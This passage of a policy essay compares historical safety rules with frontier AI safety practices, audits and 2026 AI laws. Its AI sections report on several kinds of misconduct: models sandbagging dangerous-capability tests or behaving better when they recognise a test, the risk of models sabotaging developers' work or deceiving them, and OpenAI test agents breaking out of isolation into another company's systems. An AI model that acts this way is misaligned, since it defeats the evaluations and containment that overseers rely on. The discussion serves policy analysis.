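| Washington, 2025 | Yes | Yes, though disputed | Yes | No | No law after 22 months |

Lawmakers seem to respond more to whether many people die at once than to whether the public can identify the dead. The NTSB's cases since 2008 include 214 deaths outside the Washington collision, more than three times the number killed in it. Those deaths averaged about 13 a year and mostly came a few at a time. For example, a 2019 collision in Ketchikan, Alaska, killed six people and led the NTSB to discuss the lack of a requirement for ADS-B In on small commercial flights, but no mandate followed.

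Congress passed the 1838 boiler law while people still argued about why boilers exploded, so lawmakers don't need to know the cause of an accident to pass a law. They may need to know it to pass a good one, because if they are unsure of the cause, they can require an inspection but may not be able to say what the inspector should look for.

Having a remedy ready before an accident explains how quickly a rule follows better than any other condition. The 1938 drug law and the train control law both started from bills that had already passed the Senate or were close to final passage, while the regulator had to develop the blowout-preventer standard after the accident. But a prepared remedy can also go unused for years. A law comparable in strength to the Franklin Institute's draft came 16 years after it, and the recommendation on ADS-B In has been pending for longer.

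The 1838 act failed largely because it created no competent inspectors, and the 1852 act worked better because it created them. But an institution may have the power to act and not use it. The British government could have changed its fire guidance at any time after the Lakanal House fire, and the FAA could have required ADS-B In without Congress.

In every case where lawmakers acted slowly or weakly, powerful opponents resisted: steamboat owners, ministers who wanted less regulation, the oil industry or the Pentagon. This is strong evidence that opposition matters, but it is partly circular, because an accident can weaken opponents and historians tend to call opposition weak once a law has passed. It would be fairer to assess beforehand who would have to pay and whether they could block a vote.

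We cannot tell from these seven accidents how much each condition matters, because the accidents are famous cases and the conditions come from their histories. A better test is to use the conditions to predict an outcome nobody yet knows, such as that of the talks on ADS-B In. Airlines and private owners have largely accepted a requirement in some form, while the Pentagon still objects to parts of it. If the conditions are right, Congress is likely to require receivers in civilian aircraft fairly soon and give the military broader exemptions or more time.

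## Requirements made before a disaster, and requirements made too soon

Federal regulation of American civil aviation began in 1926 largely because aviation companies asked for it, even though people in aviation often say that safety rules are written in blood. Rules on genetic engineering and on chemicals that destroy ozone also came before anyone could identify a victim.

### Companies that wanted a regulator

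In the early 1920s anyone in the United States could buy a surplus military aeroplane for a few hundred dollars and sell rides in it. TIME reported accident figures for 1922 from the industry's Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce. Established companies operated half of the country's 1,200 civil aircraft and had 12 accidents that injured seven people. Travelling "gypsy" pilots had 122 accidents that injured 100. If they flew the other half of the aircraft, their accident rate per aircraft was about ten times as high. The chamber had an interest in blaming the travelling pilots, but passengers had no way to tell a safe operator from a dangerous one.

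Many aviation leaders thought that the public would not trust air travel without federal regulation, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Government Role in Civil Aviation*. Their opponents distrusted government interference or wanted to leave regulation to the states. A 1925 law strengthened the case for federal regulation by letting private companies carry airmail under contract. This attracted large investors, who would lose money if other people's crashes frightened customers away.

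An accident played some part in the Air Commerce Act of 1926. In September 1925 the Navy airship *Shenandoah* crashed in a storm, and General Billy Mitchell publicly accused the government of neglecting aviation. President Coolidge responded by appointing a board under the banker Dwight Morrow. The board heard 99 witnesses and reported in just over a month, according to Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*. It recommended a bureau in the Department of Commerce to promote civil flying. The crash helps explain why Congress acted in 1926, but it doesn't explain what Congress required, since licensing civil pilots would have done nothing for a Navy airship.

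Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The first regulations followed on 31 December, as the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* recounts. They required licences for aircraft flying between states or abroad, and for their pilots and mechanics. Anyone who failed to apply by 1 May 1927 faced a $500 fine. Flights within one state did not need a federal licence, but everyone using the federal airways had to follow the traffic rules.

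Only about four years passed between the chamber's plea to Congress and these deadlines. One reason was that, in return, the industry got light beacons and other navigation aids built and run by the government. The Act also left most details to the regulator, and Congress later corrected the Act's design. For example, the agency that ran the airways also investigated accidents on them, so it sometimes had to judge its own work, and Congress eventually gave the investigations to an independent body.

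### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was working with DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not rule out a danger to his staff, so he held off on experiments that might transfer the genes to the bacterium.

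In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause such experiments. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, that the work could resume under strict conditions. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that year, wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that "concentric circles of ignorance" surrounded any attempt to weigh benefits against hazards.

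The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They matched each type of experiment to a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and protective clothing. They also set levels of biological containment, the second of which required bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Nobody knew whether the danger was real, but an inspector could check whether a laboratory had the required equipment and strain.

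The guidelines were a condition of funding, not a law. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) explains that at first they bound only research the NIH supported. Other federal agencies then adopted them for their own grants, and most companies complied voluntarily. Congress considered bills to cover everyone, but none reached a vote in either chamber in 1977 or 1978. Johnson reports that several states and localities adopted controls, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977. The National Library of Medicine's account is therefore wrong to say that no state or local controls became law.

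By 1978 the NIH had concluded that its rules were stricter than necessary. It relaxed them that December and set a procedure for further changes. The NIH would publish each proposal at least 30 days before a meeting, its advisory committee would debate the proposal in public, and the director would decide. The committee also gained 14 members, six of them from outside biology, which made it harder to dismiss later changes as self-serving. In July 1981 the NIH exempted most experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 percent of studies used. Two prominent scientists wanted to make all the rules voluntary, but the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

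This research caused no known epidemic, but if the danger was as small as scientists later believed, the guidelines did little to prevent one. In hindsight they were too strict, but the NIH began to relax them within three years.

### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were rising into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone. That ozone blocks ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but the chemical industry resisted wider limits for years.

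In 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole, a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, argues that this warning led to a treaty only because the conditions for one were already in place. The UN Environment Programme had spent years building a forum for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont now expected to profit from substitutes for ozone-depleting CFCs. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which set a timetable for halving the use of the main CFCs by 1998.

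Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the ozone hole influenced the talks less than people assume. The measurements that firmly tied the hole to CFCs came just after the signing. Benedick was well placed to know what the negotiators discussed, but the hole may still have made politicians at home more willing to accept a treaty.

The protocol bound the governments that ratified it, which then had to regulate their own companies. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. The parties planned from the start to review the limits as evidence came in, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs. According to The Option Space, the world has since cut ozone-depleting substances by 98 percent from 1990 levels.

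| Requirement | What took the place of a disaster | Whom it bound | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Commerce Act, 1926 | Companies' need for public trust | Aircraft, pilots and mechanics in interstate or foreign commerce | Fines |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | Scientists' warning and pause | Federally funded researchers | Loss of funding |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | The ozone hole and a prepared treaty process | Governments that ratified | Mainly trade restrictions on outsiders |

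These cases disprove the claim that safety rules always follow deaths, but they don't suggest that early rules are easy to get. In each case, people who could have blocked the rule wanted it or came to accept it. The recombinant DNA guidelines show the limits of such support most clearly. Scientists could bind themselves through the agency that funded them, but Congress never required private companies to follow the guidelines.

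### The man with the red flag

In 1865 Parliament passed the Locomotive Act to control steam engines on British roads. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), the Act required each engine to have a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. It also set speed limits of four miles an hour in the country and two in towns.

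The engines were dangerous. Some weighed 12 to 14 tons and frightened horses in narrow lanes, and members of Parliament cited fatal accidents. But the members had little idea how to prevent more. Some wanted the man at least 100 yards ahead, others at most 100 yards, and others directly in front of the engine. One member objected that slow engines would obstruct traffic more than fast ones and suggested ten miles an hour for London. Carriage operators and railway companies, which stood to lose business, had lobbied for strict limits.

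Parliament could not know in 1865 that engineers would build much lighter vehicles. The Act covered every road vehicle not pulled by animals, so when petrol cars weighing about a ton appeared in the 1880s, the law treated them like traction engines. An amendment in 1878 had dropped the national requirement for a flag but still required a man on foot. Parliament freed light vehicles from these rules in 1896 and set them a speed limit of 14 miles an hour.

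Critics have long blamed the Act for the loss of Britain's early lead in motor cars. Lindsey repeats this claim without trying to prove it. Carl Benz patented his petrol car in Germany in 1886, so the Act could have held back petrol cars for only about ten of its 31 years. It may have done more damage to steam carriages before that, although their weight and the condition of the roads also held them back.

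### The car that would not start

The American ignition interlock failed much faster. From August 1973, most new cars would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Ford had promoted the device as an alternative to airbags. It did increase belt use. Surveys found that drivers of cars with the interlock wore belts roughly twice as often as drivers of slightly older cars.

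The seat belt interlock also infuriated people. A faulty sensor or a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop a car from starting. NHTSA knew that wearing a belt saved lives, but not how millions of owners would react to being forced to wear one. Congress prohibited the requirement in October 1974, about 14 months after it took effect.

Congress also prohibited NHTSA from requiring a belt warning that sounded for more than eight seconds. Longer warnings are much less intrusive than an interlock, and they increase belt use. When Ford voluntarily introduced a repeating chime in its 2000 models, researchers at the insurers' road safety institute found belt use of 76 percent in cars with the chime and 71 percent in those without. Congress lifted the restriction in 2012, and NHTSA issued a rule requiring longer warnings in January 2025. The backlash of 1974 accounts for at most 38 of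 the 50 years between the prohibition and the new rule, since the last 12 were ordinary rulemaking delay. The backlash also contributed to the suspension of the airbag requirement in 1976.

### Antilock brakes on trucks

When a truck's wheels lock under hard braking, the truck can skid, and a trailer can swing round into the cab. Antilock brakes prevent this by sensing when a wheel is about to lock and rapidly releasing and reapplying the brake. In 1971 NHTSA issued a standard, effective in 1975, that required heavy vehicles with air brakes to stop within a set distance without locking their wheels. Most manufacturers could meet it only with antilock systems.

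The antilock brakes had performed well enough on test tracks, but on the road they had electronic faults, and some drivers reported losing their brakes. In *PACCAR v. NHTSA* (1978), a federal appeals court found that trucks with unreliable antilock brakes might be more dangerous than trucks without them. It suspended the stopping-distance and antilock requirements until NHTSA had better evidence from vehicles in use.

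NHTSA got that evidence in the late 1980s, when it monitored 200 truck tractors with newer antilock brakes in commercial fleets. It issued a new requirement in 1995 that applied to new tractors from March 1997, 22 years after the original date. European suppliers were already selling workable systems in the early 1980s, so a better-timed American rule might have come roughly ten years sooner. American manufacturers had little reason to hurry, and truckers were wary after their experience with the first systems. In 2010 NHTSA estimated that antilock brakes on tractors had reduced crashes by a modest amount, about 3 percent.

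| Requirement | What was not yet known | Time in force | Better rule | Wait after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotive Act, 1865 | That light vehicles would come | 31 years | 14 mph limit, 1896 | None |
| Ignition interlock, 1973 | Whether owners would tolerate it | 14 months | Longer belt warnings, 2025 | 50 years |
| Truck antilock brakes, 1975 | Whether they were reliable on the road | 3 years | New antilock rule, 1995 | 17 years |
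| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | How dangerous the research was | 2.5 years in the strictest form | Revised guidelines, 1978 | None |

The long waits followed the two reversals that came from outside the agency, in which Congress and the court each removed a requirement and put nothing similar in its place. Parliament and the NIH replaced their requirements at the same time as they removed them, although Parliament took far too long to act.

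### A rule that missed the cause

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop, Continental Connection Flight 3407, crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The aircraft had slowed too much, and a device shook the control column to warn that the wings were about to lose lift. The captain pulled back when he should have pushed forward. The NTSB blamed his response but also criticised the airline's procedures and the crew's monitoring of their instruments.

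Congress responded in 2010 with a law that included a higher minimum for flying experience. Since August 2013, first officers at American airlines have generally needed 1,500 hours, up from 250. But the captain of Flight 3407 had about 3,400 hours and the first officer about 2,200, so both would have met the new minimum. The NTSB had not recommended the change.

The evidence that the rule made flying safer is weak. When the FAA wrote the detailed regulation, it found no measurable relationship between the 1,500-hour minimum and accidents. The Pilot Source Study examined the training records of new pilots at regional airlines. Pilots from structured aviation degree courses tended to do better than those who had simply accumulated more hours. These records measure success in training rather than safety in service, and some of the researchers worked for universities that sell such courses. Still,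 the result makes sense, because many pilots build up their hours by teaching beginners in small aircraft, which gives them little practice in handling an airliner with a second pilot.

The accident record that the pilots' union cites can't be credited to the 1,500-hour rule alone. After Flight 3407, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person until the Washington collision of January 2025, but the rule took effect more than four years into that 16-year period. The same law also led to new limits on pilots' working hours and to realistic training in recovering from a stall, the loss of lift that brought down Flight 3407. The stall training addressed the cause of the crash directly, but airlines did not have to provide it until 2019.

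The rule also had drawbacks. In 2014 GAO reported that 11 of the 12 regional airlines it interviewed had trouble finding enough qualified pilots, though low starting pay was part of the reason. The FAA softened the rule by accepting 1,000 hours from graduates of approved degree courses and 750 from military pilots. Congress has kept the basic figure, which the union and many of the victims' families support, and a legislator who proposes lowering it risks being blamed for the next crash.

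### Signs that a practice is ready

The best sign that a technology is reliable in service is a record of ordinary people using it in ordinary conditions. Truck antilock brakes had no such record in 1975 but had one by 1995. The record has to cover how people behave, because the seat-belt interlock failed even though it mostly worked as designed. A regulator that lacks this evidence can often get it from a limited trial. A trial of two hundred tractors was enough to change the case for truck antilock brakes, and the trial that the Transportation Secretary proposed in 1976 might have done the same for airbags.

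Inspectors must be able to tell whether a firm has complied, and they must measure something related to the harm. Congress probably chose flight hours as a requirement for pilots because they are easy to count, but they are a poor indicator of whether a pilot can recover from a stall. The NIH's containment levels were a better measure because they concerned how a dangerous organism might escape.

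Early rules will contain mistakes, so it matters who can correct them and how fast. The four-mile limit and the 1,500-hour minimum were both written into statute, so only the legislature could remove them. The recombinant DNA guidelines and the Montreal Protocol each had a standing procedure for change, which was used to loosen the guidelines and tighten the protocol. Such a procedure also gives industry repeated chances to weaken a sound rule, so the people who decide on changes need to give their reasons publicly and have nothing to gain from the outcome.

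The less a regulator knows about a practice, the more it needs the third sign, a good procedure for revision. The NIH acted when the science was highly uncertain, and did limited damage because it could relax its requirements in steps. If a practice might itself cause accidents, as the truck brakes did, such a procedure is not enough, because people may die before the regulator revises the requirement.

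Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which describes four levels of assurance that an outside audit of a frontier AI developer could provide. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible and call for pilots. Requiring the highest level by law today would risk repeating the mistake of 1975, but auditors can already provide the lowest.

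## Which safety practices are known in frontier AI, and how well

Lawmakers could require seven safety practices of frontier AI developers: outside auditing, pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities, published safety frameworks, protection of models from theft, isolation and monitoring of AI agents under test, incident reporting, and whistleblower protection. Experts broadly support these practices, and the leading developers follow most of them to some degree, but hardly anyone has measured how much harm they prevent.

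Some of the expert agreement dates from 2023, when Schuett and colleagues, in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices. Ninety-eight percent agreed at least somewhat that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict how people use their models, and hire outsiders to attack the models to find weaknesses. Only 51 people answered, and they may worry about AI more than most of their colleagues. Agreeing that a company should test its models is also easier than agreeing on what counts as passing.

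Developers have since made many of these ideas routine. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 assessment by an international group of experts, risk management became more structured during 2025, but there were still few standards, and evidence that the practices work in the real world "remains limited".

The most detailed comparison of what developers do is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its facts are more useful than its grades, because the institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and the grades are averages of seven experts' judgements with no fixed weights. The institute also had to take the companies' official reports as truthful. Anthropic came first with a C+. Fortune (2025) reported that few grades in the previous edition rose above a C.

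### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A developer tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers or automate AI research. The test usually has four steps:

1. The developer chooses tasks that require the dangerous skill.
2. It tries to draw out the most the model can do, for example by using a version trained not to refuse requests, giving it software tools and allowing many attempts.
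3. It compares the results with a threshold set in advance.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards or holds back the release.

OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 to diagnose 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3.1 Pro five research tasks from a standard set of seven, leaving out two that needed internet access. Both companies concluded that their models were below the thresholds for speeding up AI research. The Future of Life Institute found detailed testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, patchy testing at xAI, and little or nothing to assess at the other four companies it reviewed.

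These tests measure what a model can do, which is only indirect evidence of what a person could do with it. Human uplift trials measure that directly. Researchers give some participants the model and others only the internet, then compare how far each group gets with a relevant task. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised uplift trial with novices in a real laboratory, using models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic ran controlled trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7. None of the nine companies reported such a trial for its flagship model in the index. Trials with people are slow, so if a developer releases a new model every few months, its best evidence may always be about an older model.

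Even a long series of clean results leaves room for rare failures. If a model behaves dangerously in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a system fails each test independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A failure rate of 0.3 percent is therefore still plausible after 1,000 tests without a failure. In a product that people use a million times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day.

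The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might deliberately do badly at dangerous tasks, which researchers call sandbagging. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than its predecessor on tests of situational awareness, which measure how well a model understands its own circumstances, though its performance was inconsistent. Developers look for sandbagging by reading the model's written reasoning and checking its results for odd patterns. These checks can catch obvious cases, but nobody can be sure how many they miss.

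### Assessment by outsiders

In a third-party assessment, people outside the developer's control test its models or examine its practices. Four of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) named outside testers for their flagship models. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, testers had at most two to three weeks of continuous access before release. Both companies also had the final say on what to publish about the findings in their model reports. OpenAI's outside tests ended after its staff had begun using the model widely, whereas Meta's ended before its staff had done so.

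Besides testing a model themselves, outsiders can review the developer's own tests, asking whether the company ran them properly and drew reasonable conclusions from them. The Future of Life Institute found no such review for any of the nine flagship models, though there are a few earlier examples. Brundage and colleagues describe one in which METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work.

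There is some evidence that outside testing improves safety. Government institutes in Britain and the United States found problems in models before release, and the developers fixed them. This is better evidence than there is for most other practices, but it does not show that testing reduced harm, because nobody knows whether those problems would have hurt anyone.

Brundage and colleagues want to replace these short, voluntary engagements with audits that examine a whole company. They argue that an accurate test of one model can still mislead, because the company may run a riskier model internally or change the public model's tools and filters a week later. Their four levels of audit differ mainly in how much the auditor has to accept without checking.

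| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Available |
| 2 | At least several months | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
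| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

At the first level, auditors use the model much as a customer would, with some extra access, and largely believe what the company tells them. At the second level, they repeat a sample of the company's tests, interview staff, and check that the model they examined is the one the public gets. The evidence in the index includes no second-level audit, although it runs to June 2026, when it was hoped such audits would be feasible.

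The authors say their cost estimates are rough guesses. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain business if the law required audits. But they are frank about the weaknesses of current practice, including their own field's dependence on developers for access and sometimes money.

### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework commits a developer to particular safeguards if its models become dangerous in particular ways. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published one. The other four companies in the index have not, though some have signed general safety commitments.

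Publishing a safety framework is weaker evidence that a company uses a safety practice than fitting a brake is. Few of the thresholds in these frameworks are numerical, so outsiders often cannot tell when a model has crossed one. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's internal safety advisers, and xAI's framework gives nobody clear authority to stop a release.

Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if the danger became too great, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement. The companies have a reason to do this, since a developer that pauses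 alone may lose its customers to one that continues, just as the maker of a safer but more expensive saw may lose customers to cheaper competitors.

### Securing models and containing agents

Training an AI model produces a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Protecting weights means limiting who can access them, recording each access, and securing the computers that store them against hackers and disloyal employees.

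Companies and regulators agree on information security more than on most safety practices. Of the four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues compared, it was the only one that company policies, American state laws and the European code of practice all covered in full. It is much less clear whether the protection is good enough. Thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and the Future of Life Institute did not try to grade weight security because companies disclose so little about it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the details of the defences would help attackers, but it means that only an inspector with confidential access could check those defences.

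An AI agent carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers isolate an agent under test by cutting it off from systems it could damage, and monitor it by having people or software review what it does. Isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Monitoring may also catch a problem too late. One of the institute's reviewers objected that "detection is not prevention", though monitoring that can halt an agent can prevent some harm.

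Anthropic monitors the behavior of the models its staff use, and Google DeepMind has made commitments on monitoring. But the risks of models that developers use only internally remain poorly examined. One failure or one uneventful year is little evidence of how often containment works. To measure that, developers would need to count attempted escapes as well as successful ones.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

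Incident reporting means recording failures and sending the records to somebody who can look for patterns. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that official bodies define incidents differently. The European Union's definition of a serious incident covers harm that has happened. California's also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer and raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is harmed.

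Near misses matter most where disasters are rare, because people can study them before anyone dies. Established high-risk industries collect them systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. It also isn't settled whether a fault that affects thousands of users counts as one incident or thousands, so nobody can calculate a reliable incident rate. Automated monitoring alone cannot solve the problem. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

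Employees often know about a problem before any outsider does. Whistleblower protection gives them a way to report it and bars the company from punishing them for doing so. According to the Future of Life Institute, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published whistleblowing policies, while Meta and Google DeepMind have disclosed parts of theirs. Even the better policies give little detail on how the company would investigate a report. A company's practice can also differ from its policy. The institute's reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

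*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, supported whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harm after release. It also pointed out that AI lacks a "rigorous science" of evaluation.

### How the practices compare

The table grades each practice on the three senses of "known". A "strong" grade for expert agreement means experts agree that developers should follow the practice, though experts may not have settled the details.

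| Practice | Expert agreement | Use by leading developers, 2025–26 | Measured effect on harm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Strong; Schuett and colleagues | Fairly wide: four of nine in detail, one in part; Future of Life Institute | Little evidence; *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Third-party assessment | Strong; Schuett and colleagues | Partial: four of nine name outside testers; Future of Life Institute | Indirect: developers fixed some problems before release; Brundage and colleagues |
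| Published safety framework | Fairly strong on publishing safety practices; Bommasani and colleagues | Fairly wide: five of nine; Future of Life Institute | Little evidence; *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Protection of weights | Strong; Brundage and colleagues | Unclear: companies disclose little; Future of Life Institute | Little evidence; *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Isolation and monitoring of agents | Moderate; Future of Life Institute | Partial: some monitoring at leading companies; Future of Life Institute | Little evidence; *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
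| Incident reporting | Strong in principle; Bommasani and colleagues | Partial: no widely adopted near-miss system; Sidhu and colleagues | Little evidence, partly because records are not comparable; Sidhu and colleagues |
| Whistleblower protection | Strong; Bommasani and colleagues | Limited: two of nine publish a policy; Future of Life Institute | Little evidence; *International AI Safety Report 2026* |

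Four of these practices have a long record in other fields, although the last column looks equally bleak for all of them. Airlines report incidents, banks control access to sensitive systems, accountants audit companies, and many industries protect whistleblowers. This record shows that firms can follow these practices at a bearable cost, and it also shows how the practices go wrong. Auditors missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on auditors' dependence on fees from a few large clients. They draw a similar lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the regulator had left too much of the checking to the manufacturer.

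Tests for dangerous capabilities, and frameworks that tie safeguards to the results, largely lack precedents outside AI. Containing AI agents is partly new. Computer security specialists have isolated suspicious programs for decades, but those programs did not usually make a new plan when the first one failed. Experience from other fields is therefore a weaker guide for these practices.

### Are they ready to be required?

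Supporters of a requirement can point out that several of the largest developers already do much of what the law would mandate. The cost also looks small. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death avoided, a $1 million audit pays for itself if every 14 audits prevent one expected death. A small reduction in risk would therefore be enough, such as lowering the chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people by one in 14,000. This calculation leaves out the cost of delaying a useful product, and nobody knows whether audits reduce the risk even that much.

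Waiting for outcome data could also delay action until after a disaster. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should draw on modelling, experiments and the history of other technologies as well as on past harm. Meanwhile, voluntary practice can get worse, as the weakened pledges show, and careful developers bear costs that careless ones avoid.

Sceptics answer that mandating an immature practice could turn it into a formality. If a model can recognise a test, a law that requires the test may produce reassuring results without making the model much safer. A fixed list of tests would also soon be out of date. Like the 1,500-hour minimum for airline pilots, it could be easy to check but a poor guide to safety.

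There may also be too few assessors. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on the models in the index. Irregular, which specialises in computer security, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, each worked with OpenAI and Meta. Five of the nine companies named no outside tester, so requiring outside testing of every company would give a small group of specialists much more work. It could also attract less competent firms willing to approve anything.

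The sceptics' objections are strongest against a rule that would let a company release a model because it had passed a particular test. They are weaker against a duty to run serious tests, disclose the methods and let a competent outsider check them, because that duty does not depend on the tests being right and would help people find out when they are wrong. The objections hardly apply to whistleblower protection or basic controls on access to model weights, neither of which requires anyone to predict what a model will do. Incident reporting needs an agreed definition of an incident first, but regulators could start with a rough one and revise it as reports come in.

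## What AI law requires by December 2026, and what moved lawmakers

By early December 2026, binding safety rules for frontier AI developers were in force in the European Union and California, and New York and Illinois had passed laws that would take effect on 1 January 2027. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's systems. Members of both parties in Congress responded with bills, but Congress had not passed any comparable law.

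### The bill that California's governor vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from January 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

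OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that size and cost are poor guides to danger, because a small model in a risky setting can do more harm than a large one doing routine work. His objection has some merit, but the later state laws also define frontier models by computing power. Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice, which became the 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues.

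### Europe's rules for the largest models

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The proposal regulated AI by its use, such as hiring or policing. This left a gap when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because people used a single model for many purposes. Negotiators added duties for general-purpose models over objections from France, Germany and Italy, which preferred codes of conduct. They reached a deal in December 2023.

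The strictest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has such risk. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, restrict a model and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

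A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. It calls for outside evaluators in most cases, and for incident reports within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a developer that does not sign must still show the Commission that it complies with the Act.

### California, New York and Illinois

Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. Since January 2026, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations have had to publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it omits the vetoed bill's audits and shutdown requirement.

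New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law before signing it that December. Sidhu and colleagues point out that an earlier version tied its definition of an incident to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, while the final version uses California's definition.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as largely modelled on the other two laws but with annual independent audits for large developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the law uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit checks whether a developer complies, so a company could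 pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

| Measure | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for the largest models | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Framework, release reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
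| Illinois SB 315 | Incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protection | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, second stage | Framework and annual outside audit | January 2028 |

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models there as everywhere else.

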